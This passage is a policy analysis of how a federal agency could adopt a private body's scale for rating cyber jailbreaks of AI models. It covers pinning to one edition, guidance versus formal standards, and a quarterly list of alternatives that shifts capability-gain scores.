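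If an agency incorporates a private body's standard into a regulation by reference, the Office of the Federal Register must approve the reference, and the text must be reasonably available to the people it affects. The approval covers only one edition, which continues to apply until the agency amends its rule, even if the private body publishes a new one. This prevents an industry group from changing federal law by editing its own document, but it also means the rule could still cite version 1.0 after the industry has moved to version 4.

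Guidance is enough for a voluntary review. An agency could announce that from March 1, 2027, it will rate cyber jailbreaks using a named edition of the Forum's scale, with two raters who do not work for a developer. The agency would have to state in the announcement which ratings can lead to a request for delay. It could switch to a newer edition within weeks.

A more formal standard would be fairer but slower. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to develop one, so a standard begun in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, would be due in 2029. In the meantime, an agency could use the Forum's scale and ask a consensus body to take it over, which would give security researchers and customers a vote on later editions.

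Fixing the edition does not fix the results, because the Forum's baseline, like the one in Anthropic's draft scale, moves as other models improve.

The agency could publish a dated list of the models and tools that count as existing alternatives and update it every three months. Suppose a jailbreak scores 2 for capability gain in January and the agency restricts the model. In March a rival releases a model that will do the same things for anyone who asks, and the agency adds it to the list on April 1. The score falls to 0, and the restriction ends. The developer could have predicted this from the day the rival's model launched. The list would attract lobbying because each addition could lower other companies' scores. The agency should therefore publish its reason for every change.
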